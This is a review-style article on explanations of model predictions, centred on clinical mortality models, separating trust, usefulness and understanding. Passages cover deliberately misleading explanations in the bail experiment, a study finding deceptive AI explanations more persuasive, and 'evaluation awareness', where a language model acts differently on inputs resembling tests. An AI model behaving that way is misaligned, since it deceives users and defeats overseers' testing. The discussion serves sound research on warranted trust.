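# Trust, usefulness and understanding as separate goals of explaining model predictions

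## What can an explanation of a prediction be for?

In machine learning, an explanation is information that accompanies a model's prediction and should tell a person why the model made it. Demand for explanations grew with the use of black boxes, models whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they don't understand. Most explanations of black boxes are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces them after the prediction. An explanation may make people trust the model, help them make better decisions, or show them how the model arrived at its output, and people often treat these three goals as one. *What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) reports a general view that explainability is critical to clinicians' trust, although the field lacks concrete definitions of a usable explanation.

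### A model that predicts death within a day

Researchers have built many models that predict death from a patient's electronic record. *Clinical Language Understanding Evaluation (CLUE)* (2022), a set of test tasks for software that processes clinical notes, includes predicting death within 24, 48 or 72 hours. Suppose a hospital uses a model that predicts death within 24 hours, and the model raises an alert for a patient on a ward.

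When a model predicts that a patient will die within a day, the clinician has to act on the alert or ignore it. In *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (Stanford HAI, 2021), Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford University, argues that by then it is too late to intervene medically. He says the clinician should call the family, and to decide to do that needs only the model's record, for instance that nine of its last ten such predictions came true. Even that record is incomplete, because it leaves out the deaths that came without an alert. *Improving palliative care with deep learning* (Avati, Jung and colleagues, 2018) describes a model Shah helped build that predicts death 3 to 12 months ahead, so that a palliative care team has time to attend to seriously ill patients' comfort and wishes. When the model was set so that nine in ten of its positive predictions were right, it identified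 34% of the patients who died.

An engineer wants to know whether a model will stay accurate outside the test data. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined hospital mortality models that take diagnostic billing codes as inputs. Hospitals finalise these codes only after discharge, so a model that depends on them scores well on old records but loses that advantage with current patients. A list of the model's most influential inputs could expose the fault. *ISeeU2* (2020) describes an intensive-care model that works from nursing notes. Notes on patients who died were longer, and the model had learned to treat the padding characters added to short notes as evidence of survival. A clinician can't use that fact, but an engineer learns from it that the score may shift if nurses change how they write.

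The hospital decides whether to install the model and is accountable for it afterwards. It needs staff to follow the alerts that deserve it, and it needs to reconstruct how a bad decision was made. In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) say that auditors and regulators require a review of the system's overall performance and a record of the decisions that both people and algorithms made. They also call an explanation useless to anyone whose role it does not fit. That seems too strong here, since a hospital would want to know that its engineer had found billing codes among the inputs.

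### What counts as success

Trust is a person's attitude that a model will do what they need it to do. It differs from reliance, which is whether the person follows a prediction. A nurse may distrust an alert and follow it anyway because hospital policy says so. If the only aim is trust, any explanation that raises trust succeeds, even if the model is bad. Gilpin and colleagues warn of systems that become trusted without being trustworthy, and compare them to "dark patterns", interface designs that trick users into acting against their own goals. A better standard is warranted trust, which matches how well the model performs the task in question, so an explanation of a poor model succeeds when it lowers trust.

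Lipton (2018) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that if trust is simply confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model should warrant trust without an explanation. He adds, however, that people may care about which cases a model gets right as well as how many. Handing control to a model does not, on average, make decisions worse if it errs only where humans err too. A human still needs to watch a model that errs on cases humans would have got right. An explanation of a single prediction might help that person identify those cases, which an overall accuracy figure cannot do.

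The usefulness of an explanation is how much it improves people's decisions. To measure it, researchers need to compare people who see the prediction and the explanation with people who see only the prediction. Suppose clinicians decide correctly for 75 of 100 patients unaided, 83 when they see the model's prediction, and 85 when they also see the explanation. The explanation adds 2 correct decisions per 100 patients, and the prediction adds the other 8. If researchers compared clinicians who saw both with unaided clinicians, they would wrongly attribute all 10 to the explanation. Usefulness can be negative if the explanation persuades people to follow wrong predictions or reject right ones.

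How much an explanation can improve a decision depends on the decision. In the system that Avati and colleagues built, a palliative care doctor always reads the patient's history before deciding whether to start a consultation, so the explanation only has to convince the doctor that the chart is worth opening.

Understanding a model's internals means knowing correctly how it computes its outputs. An explanation provides this understanding only if it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model actually computed, and the person grasps it. One test of that grasp is simulatability, or how well the person can predict the model's output on a new case. Lipton describes a very strict version, in which a person must work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in reasonable time. Large models of any type fail this test. The network of Avati and colleagues, for example, has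 13,654 inputs and 18 hidden layers of 512 units each, or about 11 million weights. Linear models with very many inputs also fail, and a deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

A person can understand a mechanism and still not know what to do. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a car's "check engine" light. The light came on because the car's software detected irregularities in the fuel flow, but the driver needs to know that the car should go to a mechanic.

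### Explaining the model and explaining the disease

An explanation of a medical prediction is about the model, but a reader can easily mistake it for an account of the patient's illness. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, note that "explanation" in this field generally refers to how a model works, not how the world works. Lipton gives an example in which the difference matters. A model that predicted death from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma, presumably because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and more of them lived. The explanation "asthma lowered the score" is correct, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that asthma protects against pneumonia. A hospital that used the score to decide who needed urgent care might withdraw the treatment that had kept the asthmatic patients alive.

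### Forms of explanation

Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. It is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The table shows an invented risk score with three inputs. (Lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.)

| Input | Weight | Average patient | This patient | Contribution |
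|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age in years | 0.02 | 60 | 80 | 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 |
| Breaths per minute | 0.1 | 18 | 28 | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 |
| Blood lactate, mmol/L | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 |

The average patient scores 1.2 + 1.8 + 0.75 = 3.75. This patient scores 1.6 + 2.8 + 2.75 = 7.15. The three contributions add up to the difference of 3.4, and lactate supplies more than half of it. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, also presents its results as a baseline, a contribution from each input and a final prediction. Broniatowski compares its charts to a picture of linear regression coefficients.

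The contributions depend on the baseline. If the patient is instead compared with an average intensive-care patient, aged 65, with 26 breaths per minute and a lactate of 4.5, the contributions become 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, although neither the patient nor the model has changed. In this small model, the weights and inputs are the whole computation, so a reader of the table understands the internals completely. No such table exists for a network with 11 million weights, and an attribution for one of its predictions only summarizes the computation.

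A heat map is a feature attribution for an image, in which colour marks the regions that mattered most to the prediction. One common method calculates how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. Lipton cautions that the result is local and moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. Gilpin and colleagues describe a heat map on a cancer image that highlights the name of the hospital where the scan took place, so a heat map can be accurate even when the model is faulty.

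An explanation by similar cases lists the earlier examples closest to the present one in the model's representation of the data. Lipton compares this to doctors citing case studies to support a treatment plan. The reader gets something familiar to compare, but has to guess which shared features made the cases similar.

A counterfactual explanation describes how the prediction would change if some input were different. Avati and colleagues deleted every occurrence of one code (a diagnosis, a procedure or a drug) from a patient's record, ran the model again and measured the drop in the log of the predicted probability. They repeated this for each code and listed the five with the largest drops in each category, which combined many counterfactuals into a feature attribution. The drops show how the prediction depends on the codes in the record, not what would happen if, for example, the patient's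 cancer were cured.

In one of the two published examples, the patient died and had a predicted probability of 0.946. The most influential code, a history of bladder cancer, had an influence of 0.0051. If the logarithm used is natural, deleting that code would lower the prediction only to about 0.941. No item on the list makes much difference, probably because other entries carry the same information, even though the list looks like a set of reasons. The other patient had a probability of 0.909 but was still alive after a year, making the prediction a false positive. Cancer of the rectum and its spread to the liver both ranked high in that explanation, and the number of scans on record ranked higher still. A doctor might well find this explanation more convincing than the first, and might not be wrong to act on it. The palliative care team reviewed 50 randomly chosen patients with high scores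 and judged all of them suitable for referral, including any who lived longer than a year.

A written rationale is an explanation in ordinary language that a language model produces for its own output or another model's. Lipton describes a similar early system, in which one model chose actions and another learned to imitate human players' remarks about their strategy. Such training rewards resemblance to human explanations, so the text may be plausible and still misdescribe the decision.

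### Where the purposes coincide and where they separate

Shah sorts explanations into three kinds by purpose. Engineers' explanations cover how a model works, causal explanations cover why the input yielded the output, and trust-inducing explanations provide whatever people need to trust a model and deploy it. The kinds can overlap. The first corresponds to understanding a model's internals and the third to trust. The causal kind is harder to place, because its definition refers to the model's input and output while Shah's examples of it concern the causes of disease. Shah treats usefulness as what ultimately matters, in the sense of whether the clinician does right by the patient, rather than as a separate kind of explanation.

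All three kinds of explanation are available for the atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease risk equation, which doctors commonly use to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke over ten years. It has nine main inputs, including age, cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking and diabetes. Shah describes the calculation as multiplication and addition, so the engineers' explanation is short. There is also a causal explanation, because cholesterol and blood pressure are causes of heart attacks. Clinicians trust the equation, and the explanation suggests actions they can take, such as prescribing a drug that lowers cholesterol. The causal explanation fits less well for one input, the use of blood-pressure drugs. These drugs exist to lower the risk, so their use presumably serves as a sign of earlier high blood pressure.

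Shah's contrasting example is a model of hospital mortality in which a visit by a priest, or the assignment of consent to the next of kin, strongly indicated that a patient would soon die. These inputs help predict death but don't cause it. An engineer who lists them has described the model correctly. But a clinician wants to know why the patient is dying, and may see the priest's visit on the list, dismiss an accurate model and fail to call the family. In Shah's telling, a correct explanation has reduced trust that was warranted and made the decision worse.

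The origin of the priest example is uncertain, so it is safer to treat it as an illustration than as a documented finding. The Stanford HAI article attributes it to *Nature* but gives no author or title. A plausible source is *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, by Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018), which Shah co-wrote and which appeared in a journal from *Nature*'s publisher. Its models predicted inpatient deaths from the whole electronic record at two American medical centres, and an attribution method highlighted the entries behind a prediction. However, the main text mentions neither a priest nor the next of kin. In its worked example, the patient had metastatic breast cancer and the highlighted entries were medical: fluid around the lungs, antibiotics, a nurse's record of a high risk of pressure ulcers, and the trade name of a chest tube.

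Two papers document cases like that of the priest. *XAI for In-hospital Mortality Prediction via Multimodal ICU Data* (2023) reports attributions for 485 patients who died in hospital. It links several terms in the notes to death, including "dnr/dni", short for orders not to resuscitate or intubate, while "normal", "stable" and "clear" pushed predictions the other way. In *On the Importance of Clinical Notes in Multi-modal Learning for EHR Data* (2022), one note moved a patient's prediction sharply towards imminent death, and "dnr" stood out in the model's processing of that note. Such an order records a decision about care that people on the ward have already made.

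For this reason, Wiens, Saria, Goldenberg and colleagues (2019) reach a different verdict on such models in *Do no harm*. They write that a model may learn to associate patterns of end-of-life care with death and score very well, but its alert would still have no clinical use because the care team already knows that the patient is dying. If the priest came because staff had told the family that the patient was dying, the telephone call that Shah wants the alert to trigger has already happened. In that case, the explanation has shown the hospital that the model is of little use. Shah's argument holds for patients whom the model flags before anyone on the ward has reached the same conclusion, and a hospital could find out how many there are by comparing the times of alerts and chart entries.

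Wiens and colleagues also describe a case in which clinicians helped improve a model by reviewing an explanation of it. The model predicted infection with the gut bacterium *Clostridium difficile*. When clinicians reviewed the drugs it associated with high risk, they noticed oral vancomycin, a treatment for the infection. The model was relying on prescriptions from doctors who already suspected the infection and had begun treating it. Its developers corrected this by using only data from at least two days before the diagnosis.

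### One word for several aims

Before Shah's division appeared, Lipton had made the broader complaint that few researchers said what they meant by "interpretability". They justified it on grounds of trust, the discovery of causes, performance under changed conditions, the information a person could draw from a model, and fairness. Lipton concluded that claims about interpretability had "a quasi-scientific character". On this view, anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation should set a specific objective and give evidence that the explanation meets it. Otherwise, developers may tune a method to what people like and produce explanations that are plausible but misleading.

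The programme that established the field also combined these aims. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched its explainable AI programme in 2016. Afroogh and colleagues call trust its central objective and say it seeks decision-making that users can understand, "thereby promoting human-AI trust". The word "thereby" implies that people who understand a model will trust it, but someone who understands a bad model has good reason not to. Gilpin and colleagues describe the programme without mentioning trust, as an effort to give reasons for a neural network's predictions. For example, an explanation might say that an image shows a cat because of its cat-like ears and whiskers.

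Explanations can also let people contest a decision. In Lipton's example, an applicant who was refused a loan finds a flawed premise among the lender's reasons. Broniatowski cites American credit rules that require lenders to disclose their principal reasons and accurately describe the factors they scored. Broniatowski also cites a passage of the European Union's data protection regulation on obtaining an explanation of a decision and challenging it.

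## Do explanations make people trust a model, and is that trust warranted?

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in terms of a contract, meaning something particular that a person expects of a model. A person trusts the model if they believe it will meet a stated contract and they accept the risk that it won't. The contract often concerns accuracy, but it may also concern privacy or fairness, so the question "Do you trust this model?" is unclear unless the contract is specified. For example, a hospital might trust a mortality model to rank its patients correctly overall but doubt that it does so equally well for every ethnic group.

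This definition includes risk. Someone who can easily check the answer, or who loses nothing if it is wrong, does not need to trust the model. Jacovi and colleagues therefore argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither their trust nor the model's merit. They looked at the seven datasets in ERASER, a collection for testing explanations of language-processing models. By their rough measures, only two or three involved enough effort and possible harm for trust to matter.

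Some authors use "reliance" to mean something other than following a prediction. Jacovi and colleagues use it only for things that nobody thinks have intentions, such as a stool that holds one's weight. Afroogh and colleagues define it as depending on a system in practice because it performs consistently, whether or not the user understands it.

### When trust is warranted

A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. Jacovi and colleagues call trust in the model warranted only if this ability causes the trust, which is stricter than requiring trust to match performance. For example, a company with a large budget may build both an accurate model and an attractive interface. A doctor who trusts the model because of the interface happens to be right, but would still trust it if it got worse, so the trust is unwarranted by this definition.

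Their definition suggests a test in which researchers measure people's trust, change how well the model performs, and measure trust again. Suppose nurses rate their trust in an alert at 4 out of 5 when nine in ten alerts are right. The hospital then substitutes a version that is right only half the time. If the rating falls to 2 once the nurses have worked with the new version, much of their trust depended on the model's performance. If it stays at 4, their trust depended on something else.

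People's trust in a model can depend on how accurate it is. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) varied the accuracy that laypeople were told a model had and the accuracy they saw in practice. Both affected trust, which the researchers measured by self-report and by how often people changed their own predictions to match the model's. Strictly speaking, the second measure is of reliance rather than trust.

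An explanation can also produce warranted trust. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time but whose errors follow a pattern. Suppose it scores 100 loan applicants and gets 45 of 50 right in one group and 5 of 50 in another. If an explanation reveals this pattern, a loan officer can trust the model for the first group and distrust it for the second.

Jacovi and colleagues set two conditions for an explanation to create warranted trust by showing how a model reasons. The person must understand the model's true reasoning, and that reasoning must match what they already consider sound. A layperson may follow every step of a small decision tree for an expert task and still have no grounds for trusting it, because they don't know what good reasoning about the task looks like. People can instead base their trust on the model's behaviour, much as a patient trusts a doctor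 with a long record of correct diagnoses.

### The average relationship

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies chosen from 1,305 records in three databases, covering 2017 to 2024. They found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% interval 0.174 to 0.218), using a random-effects model, which allows the true relationship to differ from study to study.

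Squaring the correlation gives 0.038, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variance in trust. In an experiment with two groups of equal size, a correlation of this size would mean that people who saw explanations trusted the model 0.4 standard deviations more, on average, than people who did not. If we paired people at random, one from each group, the person who saw explanations would trust the model more in about 61% of pairs. The effect is real, but many people who saw no explanations would still trust the model more than many who did.

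Results also vary widely around this average. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Their estimate of the spread implies that most true correlations lie between roughly 0.01 and 0.38, so in some settings explanations and trust are almost unrelated. They describe one such case, a tool in Vienna that showed residents their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of how the tool calculated its figures, but they trusted it mainly because researchers had built it rather than a company seeking profit.

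The pooled figure is probably best treated as approximate. Atf and Lewis also report it as 0.194, with an interval of 0.174 to 0.210, and call the correlation "moderate" in the abstract and "weak" in the results. They excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics, but 30 of the 90 studies they kept measured trust by qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. Those 30 may have reported statistics, but Atf and Lewis do not explain how they yielded a correlation.

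Even an exact correlation would not show whether the trust was deserved, because a study in which explanations make people trust a bad model raises the correlation just as much as one in which the model is good. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) has the same limit. It tested explanations of a system that searches for good settings by trial and error, and trust scores rose above their baseline with all three formats. Five of the questionnaire's six subscales rose with rule-based explanations, three with visual ones and one with ordinary language. Familiarity was among the subscales that rose, and practice with the system might have raised it even without explanations.

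### Misleading explanations

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed in *How do I fool you?* that the choice of explanation can determine whether people trust a model. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to advise judges on bail. The students most wanted the model to ignore race and gender, and to consider earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

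Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students most wanted. It was 83% accurate on held-out cases. They also produced three explanations of it, each a set of if-then rules that matched the model's output in 97% to 99% of cases. The model itself consisted of readable rules, so they could show it directly to some participants as a comparison. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one explanation and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

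| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Second explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

The second and third explanations could leave out race and gender because other facts about a defendant carry much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove the point with an extreme case in which two inputs always have the same value and people object to the use of one of them. The model uses the objectionable input and the explanation uses the other, so the explanation predicts the model's output perfectly but misstates what the output depends on.

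Whether the students' trust was warranted depends on the contract. The model was equally accurate in all four conditions, so accuracy can't explain the difference between 9.1% and 88%. If the contract was that the model would not use race or gender, most students who saw the second or third explanation trusted a model that did use them. The experiment reverses the test proposed by Jacovi and colleagues, because it kept the model the same and found that trust changed with the explanation.

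Each percentage is based on only about ten people, and the students faced no consequences for trusting the wrong model. The gap is still too wide to be due to chance, and the students' written reasons showed that they had looked for race and gender. Another six students could ask for different explanations of the same model, such as how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model.

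### Empty explanations

An explanation may raise trust even if it contains no information. The idea comes from a 1970s experiment in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a library copying machine to let someone go first. When the request was for a few pages, 60% agreed if given no reason, 94% if told the person was in a rush, and 93% if given the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

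Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the same idea with a mock-up of a meal recommendation app. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. One group saw no explanations. Another saw placebos such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third saw real explanations of how the app used the details and how certain it was of its advice.

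Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the placebo group and all ten in the group with real explanations. Eight people in the placebo group felt they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with six in the group with real explanations. The placebo therefore produced a feeling of understanding as well as trust, although it contained no information about the algorithm.

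Eiband and colleagues also measured reliance. The app recommended a salad for lunch, which went against the mother's stated taste. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. With groups this small, a split of four to none would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The diet was also imaginary, so participants had little at risk by the standard of Jacovi and colleagues. Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare real explanations with placebos, because a comparison with no explanation can't separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of being given one.

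Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, followed this advice in a larger study of chess puzzles. An on-screen assistant recommended moves with no explanation, with a placebo ("This move is the most advantageous") or with a useful explanation ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"). The researchers wrote the explanations themselves. Among the 96 people who completed the survey, satisfaction with the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups.

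This result supports only half of what Eiband and colleagues found, and it concerns satisfaction, not trust. The study's design may also have made the explanations less satisfying, because each one briefly blurred the rest of the screen, which Shymanski and colleagues suspect annoyed people. The useful explanations led to better scores on later puzzles than the placebos did, but the satisfaction ratings did not show this difference.

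Poor explanations can also lower trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) gave people an image classifier with explanations that either did or didn't make sense to people. Those who saw the explanations that didn't make sense significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, even though they had watched it work. Placebo explanations may have raised trust because they gave people nothing to disagree with, while these explanations may have lowered it because pointing to an irrelevant part of a picture looks like a mistake. In both cases, the explanations changed people's opinion of the model although its performance stayed the same.

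### Explanations written by language models

Language models can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how such explanations affect people who can't check the answer themselves. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

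The first of five groups of 25 people saw only the answers. The second also saw the reasoning trace, the text the model generates before its answer, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth read an argument for the answer, written afterwards by another model, and the fifth read arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
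| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether they are right or wrong, but their figures only partly support this. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8. Each figure comes from about 100 judgements, so the smaller increase amounts to about four answers and could easily be chance. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones.

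They also calculate "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% in the group that saw no explanation, 43.9% with the one-sided argument and 40.9% with arguments on both sides. By this measure, every kind of explanation made trust slightly better founded, although people who saw an explanation still accepted about half of the wrong answers.

When people felt they understood the model, they trusted its answers much more than was warranted. Palod and colleagues asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written, but for only 56.5% of the traces. They accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found a trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they did not, although only half of all the answers in the study were right.

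The length of an explanation can have a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the explanations that accompanied answers from two earlier language models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. People were less confident when the explanation began with an admission such as "I am not sure". Such an admission helps people judge an answer only if the model is wrong more often when it makes one.

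A dishonest system could exploit these effects. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) examines explanations that support false information or discredit true information, and its title states its main result. Explanations can also reduce trust. Afroogh and colleagues describe research on chatbots that apologised for sexist answers by explaining how those answers had come about. Users took the explanations for excuses and trusted the chatbots less.

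### The argument for testing instead of explaining

If explanations are such an uncertain way to build warranted trust, people might do better to judge a model by its behaviour alone. Max Shen, a researcher at the biotechnology company Genentech, argues for this view in *Trust in AI* (2022). Shen treats an AI model as a tool, a function that turns inputs into outputs. In this account, the function has no intentions and always gives the same output for the same input, counting any random numbers as part of the input. Asking whether to trust the model then means asking what the function will do.

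Shen takes over the idea of a contract from Jacovi and colleagues and makes it more exact. A contract specifies the kind of cases the model will meet, the tasks by which to measure its behaviour, and a rule that classes the result as success or failure. For a mortality alert, the cases might be next year's patients on the ward, the task might be to calculate the share of alerts that come true, and success might mean a share of at least nine in ten. The model's trustworthiness is the probability

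P(S = 1 | B),

where S = 1 means that the model succeeds on the contract and B is the available evidence about its behaviour. Trust is warranted to the extent that it follows this probability.

Each piece of evidence in B is what Shen calls a behaviour certificate, an observation and a conclusion it supports. The observation may be a score on new data, a mathematical proof about the model's design or a discovery about its internals. If the hospital has plenty of cases of the kind named in the contract, it can estimate the probability directly by running the model on them. Otherwise, it has to infer from other cases how the model is likely to behave.

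Shen then ranks the access that a person may have to a model:

- At level 0, the person does not know that the model exists.
- At level 1, they know about it and have seen examples of its inputs and outputs, but can run it only to a limited extent.
- At level 2, they can run it on any input as often as they like, but cannot see inside it.
- At level 3, they can also see how it works.

Someone at level 2 can measure the model's performance on any task and any data. The contract consists of tasks and data, so this access is enough to judge whether the model will meet it, and level 3 is not necessary. Shen points out that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that heart patients check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker but gradually stop.

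In the other half of the argument, Shen considers someone who can see inside a complicated model but can't run it, and argues that this is not enough for trust. Programmers test long programs even after reading the code, and the behaviour of some programs can't be determined without running them. Drugs likewise have to go through trials, however convincing the theory behind them. Shen concludes that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while the ability to run the model is both. However, Shen accepts that knowing a model's internals may be enough, without running it, when both the model and the contract are simple.

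The bail experiment supports Shen's position. A student at level 2 could have changed only the race in each defendant's record and checked whether the output changed. This would have exposed what the second and third explanations concealed. The test would work even if two inputs always agreed, because the tester could invent a record in which they differ. However, the tester would have to suspect the right input.

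### What testing can miss

Shen concedes that looking inside a model has advantages, the first being that it may require less data. To be 95% confident that a model fails in fewer than one case in 1,000, a hospital must test it on about 3,000 cases without a failure, and it may not have that many patients of the relevant kind. Inspection can sometimes reveal a fault without any test cases. In Shen's example, an image classifier identified chocolate sauce from the presence of a spoon, and anyone who knows this can predict that it will fail on sauce without a spoon. Inspection is much weaker evidence that a model will succeed, because a model that has learned several sensible things may also have learned something that makes it fail.

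Inspecting a model also helps when the contract is vague. A person may see from a model's workings that it is unfair before they can say which definition of fairness it violates. Shen replies that developers should define the contract first and then build a model to fit it. That is good advice for developers, but it is less helpful to a hospital that buys a finished model and only later realizes what it cares about.

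A clinician who sees one prediction on a screen has only level 1 access, so they can't directly benefit from level 2 being sufficient. Shen proposes that developers run the tests and present the results in plain language. The clinician then has to trust the developers as well as the model. Shen observes that people who rely on an explanation have a similar problem, because they need to know whether the explanation is accurate.

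The most serious difficulty is that a model may behave differently in use than it did in tests. Jacovi and colleagues say that a test justifies trust only if its cases resemble those the model will handle in use, so that only a model able to fulfil the contract can pass. Tests of ordinary models can fail this condition, as they did for the mortality models that relied on billing codes. Shen's assumption that a model has no memory can also be wrong. If a system stores earlier conversations, they become part of its input, and a tester who starts each test afresh won't see their effect. If the developer updates the model, the earlier test results describe a different function.

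A language model might also behave differently because an input looks like a test. Safety researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell tests from real use. Such behavior is consistent with Shen's premise that the same input always gives the same output, since the test and the real case are different inputs. But a tester can then run the model many times and still learn little about how it behaves in use.

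Suppose a hospital considers it 90% likely that a model meets its contract everywhere and 10% likely that it does so only when the input looks like a test. The model then passes 1,000 recognisable tests. It would have passed them in either case, so the probabilities stay at 90% and 10%, and another million tests of the same kind would not change them. The tests do, however, all but rule out a model that fails one case in ten whether or not the input looks like a test, because such a model has almost no chance of passing all 1,000.

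The hospital would learn more from cases that carry no sign of being a test. If the second kind of model fails in 5% of real cases, 100 successes in a row on such cases would reduce the probability that the hospital has that kind from 10% to less than 0.1%. Jacovi and colleagues regard data from actual use as the most realistic evidence for this reason, although the hospital can't choose which cases arrive, and any failures affect real patients. Evidence from inside the model could also distinguish the two possibilities before anyone uses the model, if that evidence shows what the model actually computes. A written rationale would not be enough, because the model could produce the same reassuring text in both cases.

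## When does an explanation improve a decision?

Suppose a person and a model each answer yes or no to whether each of the same 100 patients has a certain disease. They agree on 70 patients and are right about 60 of them. They disagree on the other 30, so exactly one of them is right each time: the model for 20 patients and the person for 10. The model alone is therefore right about 80 patients, and the person alone about 70.

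Now suppose the person sees the model's prediction before giving a final answer and never changes an answer the model agrees with, so only the 30 disagreements matter. If they follow the model in half of these, equally often when it is right and when it is wrong, they score 60 + 10 + 5 = 75, which is better than the person alone but worse than the model alone.

An explanation may make the person follow the model more often. If the person then follows it in 80% of all disagreements, the score is 60 + 16 + 2 = 78. This explanation is merely persuasive, because it works equally well whether the model is right or wrong. A selective explanation might lead the person to follow the model in 80% of the disagreements where it is right and only 20% of those where it is wrong. The score is then 60 + 16 + 8 = 84, which neither the person nor the model could reach alone. Researchers call this complementary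 performance, or synergy.

The last column of the table shows the reverse case, in which the model is right in only 10 of the 30 disagreements and the person is right more often.

| What the person does in disagreements | Score if the model is right in 20 | Score if the model is right in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Never follows the model | 70 | 80 |
| Follows it half the time | 75 | 75 |
| Follows it 80% of the time | 78 | 72 |
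| Always follows it | 80 | 70 |
| Follows it 80% of the time when it is right, 20% when it is wrong | 84 | 84 |

A merely persuasive explanation moves the score towards the model's own. If the model is more accurate than the person, the score rises from 75 to 78, but a hospital could have scored 80 by using the model alone. If the person is more accurate, the same explanation lowers the score from 75 to 72. The selective explanation gives 84 in both situations. However well the person resolves disagreements with the model, the score can't exceed 90, because both are wrong in 10 cases. To help in those cases, an explanation would have to make people doubt their own answer.

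Following a wrong prediction counts as overreliance, but sometimes it is the best a person can do. If a person and a model disagree on 30 cases and the model is right in 20, a person who can't tell which 20 should follow the model in all 30, including the ten it gets wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that reliance is appropriate if the person follows the model when it is more likely to be right than they are, and their own judgment otherwise, given what they know at the time. In the paper's example, two loan applicants have identical records and receive identical predictions, but one repays the loan and the other defaults. Judging by outcomes, the loan officer should have followed the prediction for only one of them, but the officer had no way to know which. An explanation can raise accuracy above what the person or the model would achieve alone only if it helps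 the person distinguish between cases.

### Persuasive and selective explanations in experiments

Early experiments could rarely show whether explanations helped people choose when to follow a model or only persuaded them to follow it more often, because the models were much more accurate than the people they advised. In one experiment, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy, the model with 87.0%, and people with the model's help with 74.6%. Anything that made people follow such a model more often would have raised their accuracy.

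Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, collected results of this kind and then ran experiments with models about as accurate as the participants. In these experiments, 1,626 crowd workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. They learned after each answer whether it was right. One group saw the model's prediction and its confidence, and other groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted text that supported the predicted answer, and sometimes also text that supported the opposite one. For the logic questions, they were short arguments written by people, because no automatic method could then produce reasonable ones.

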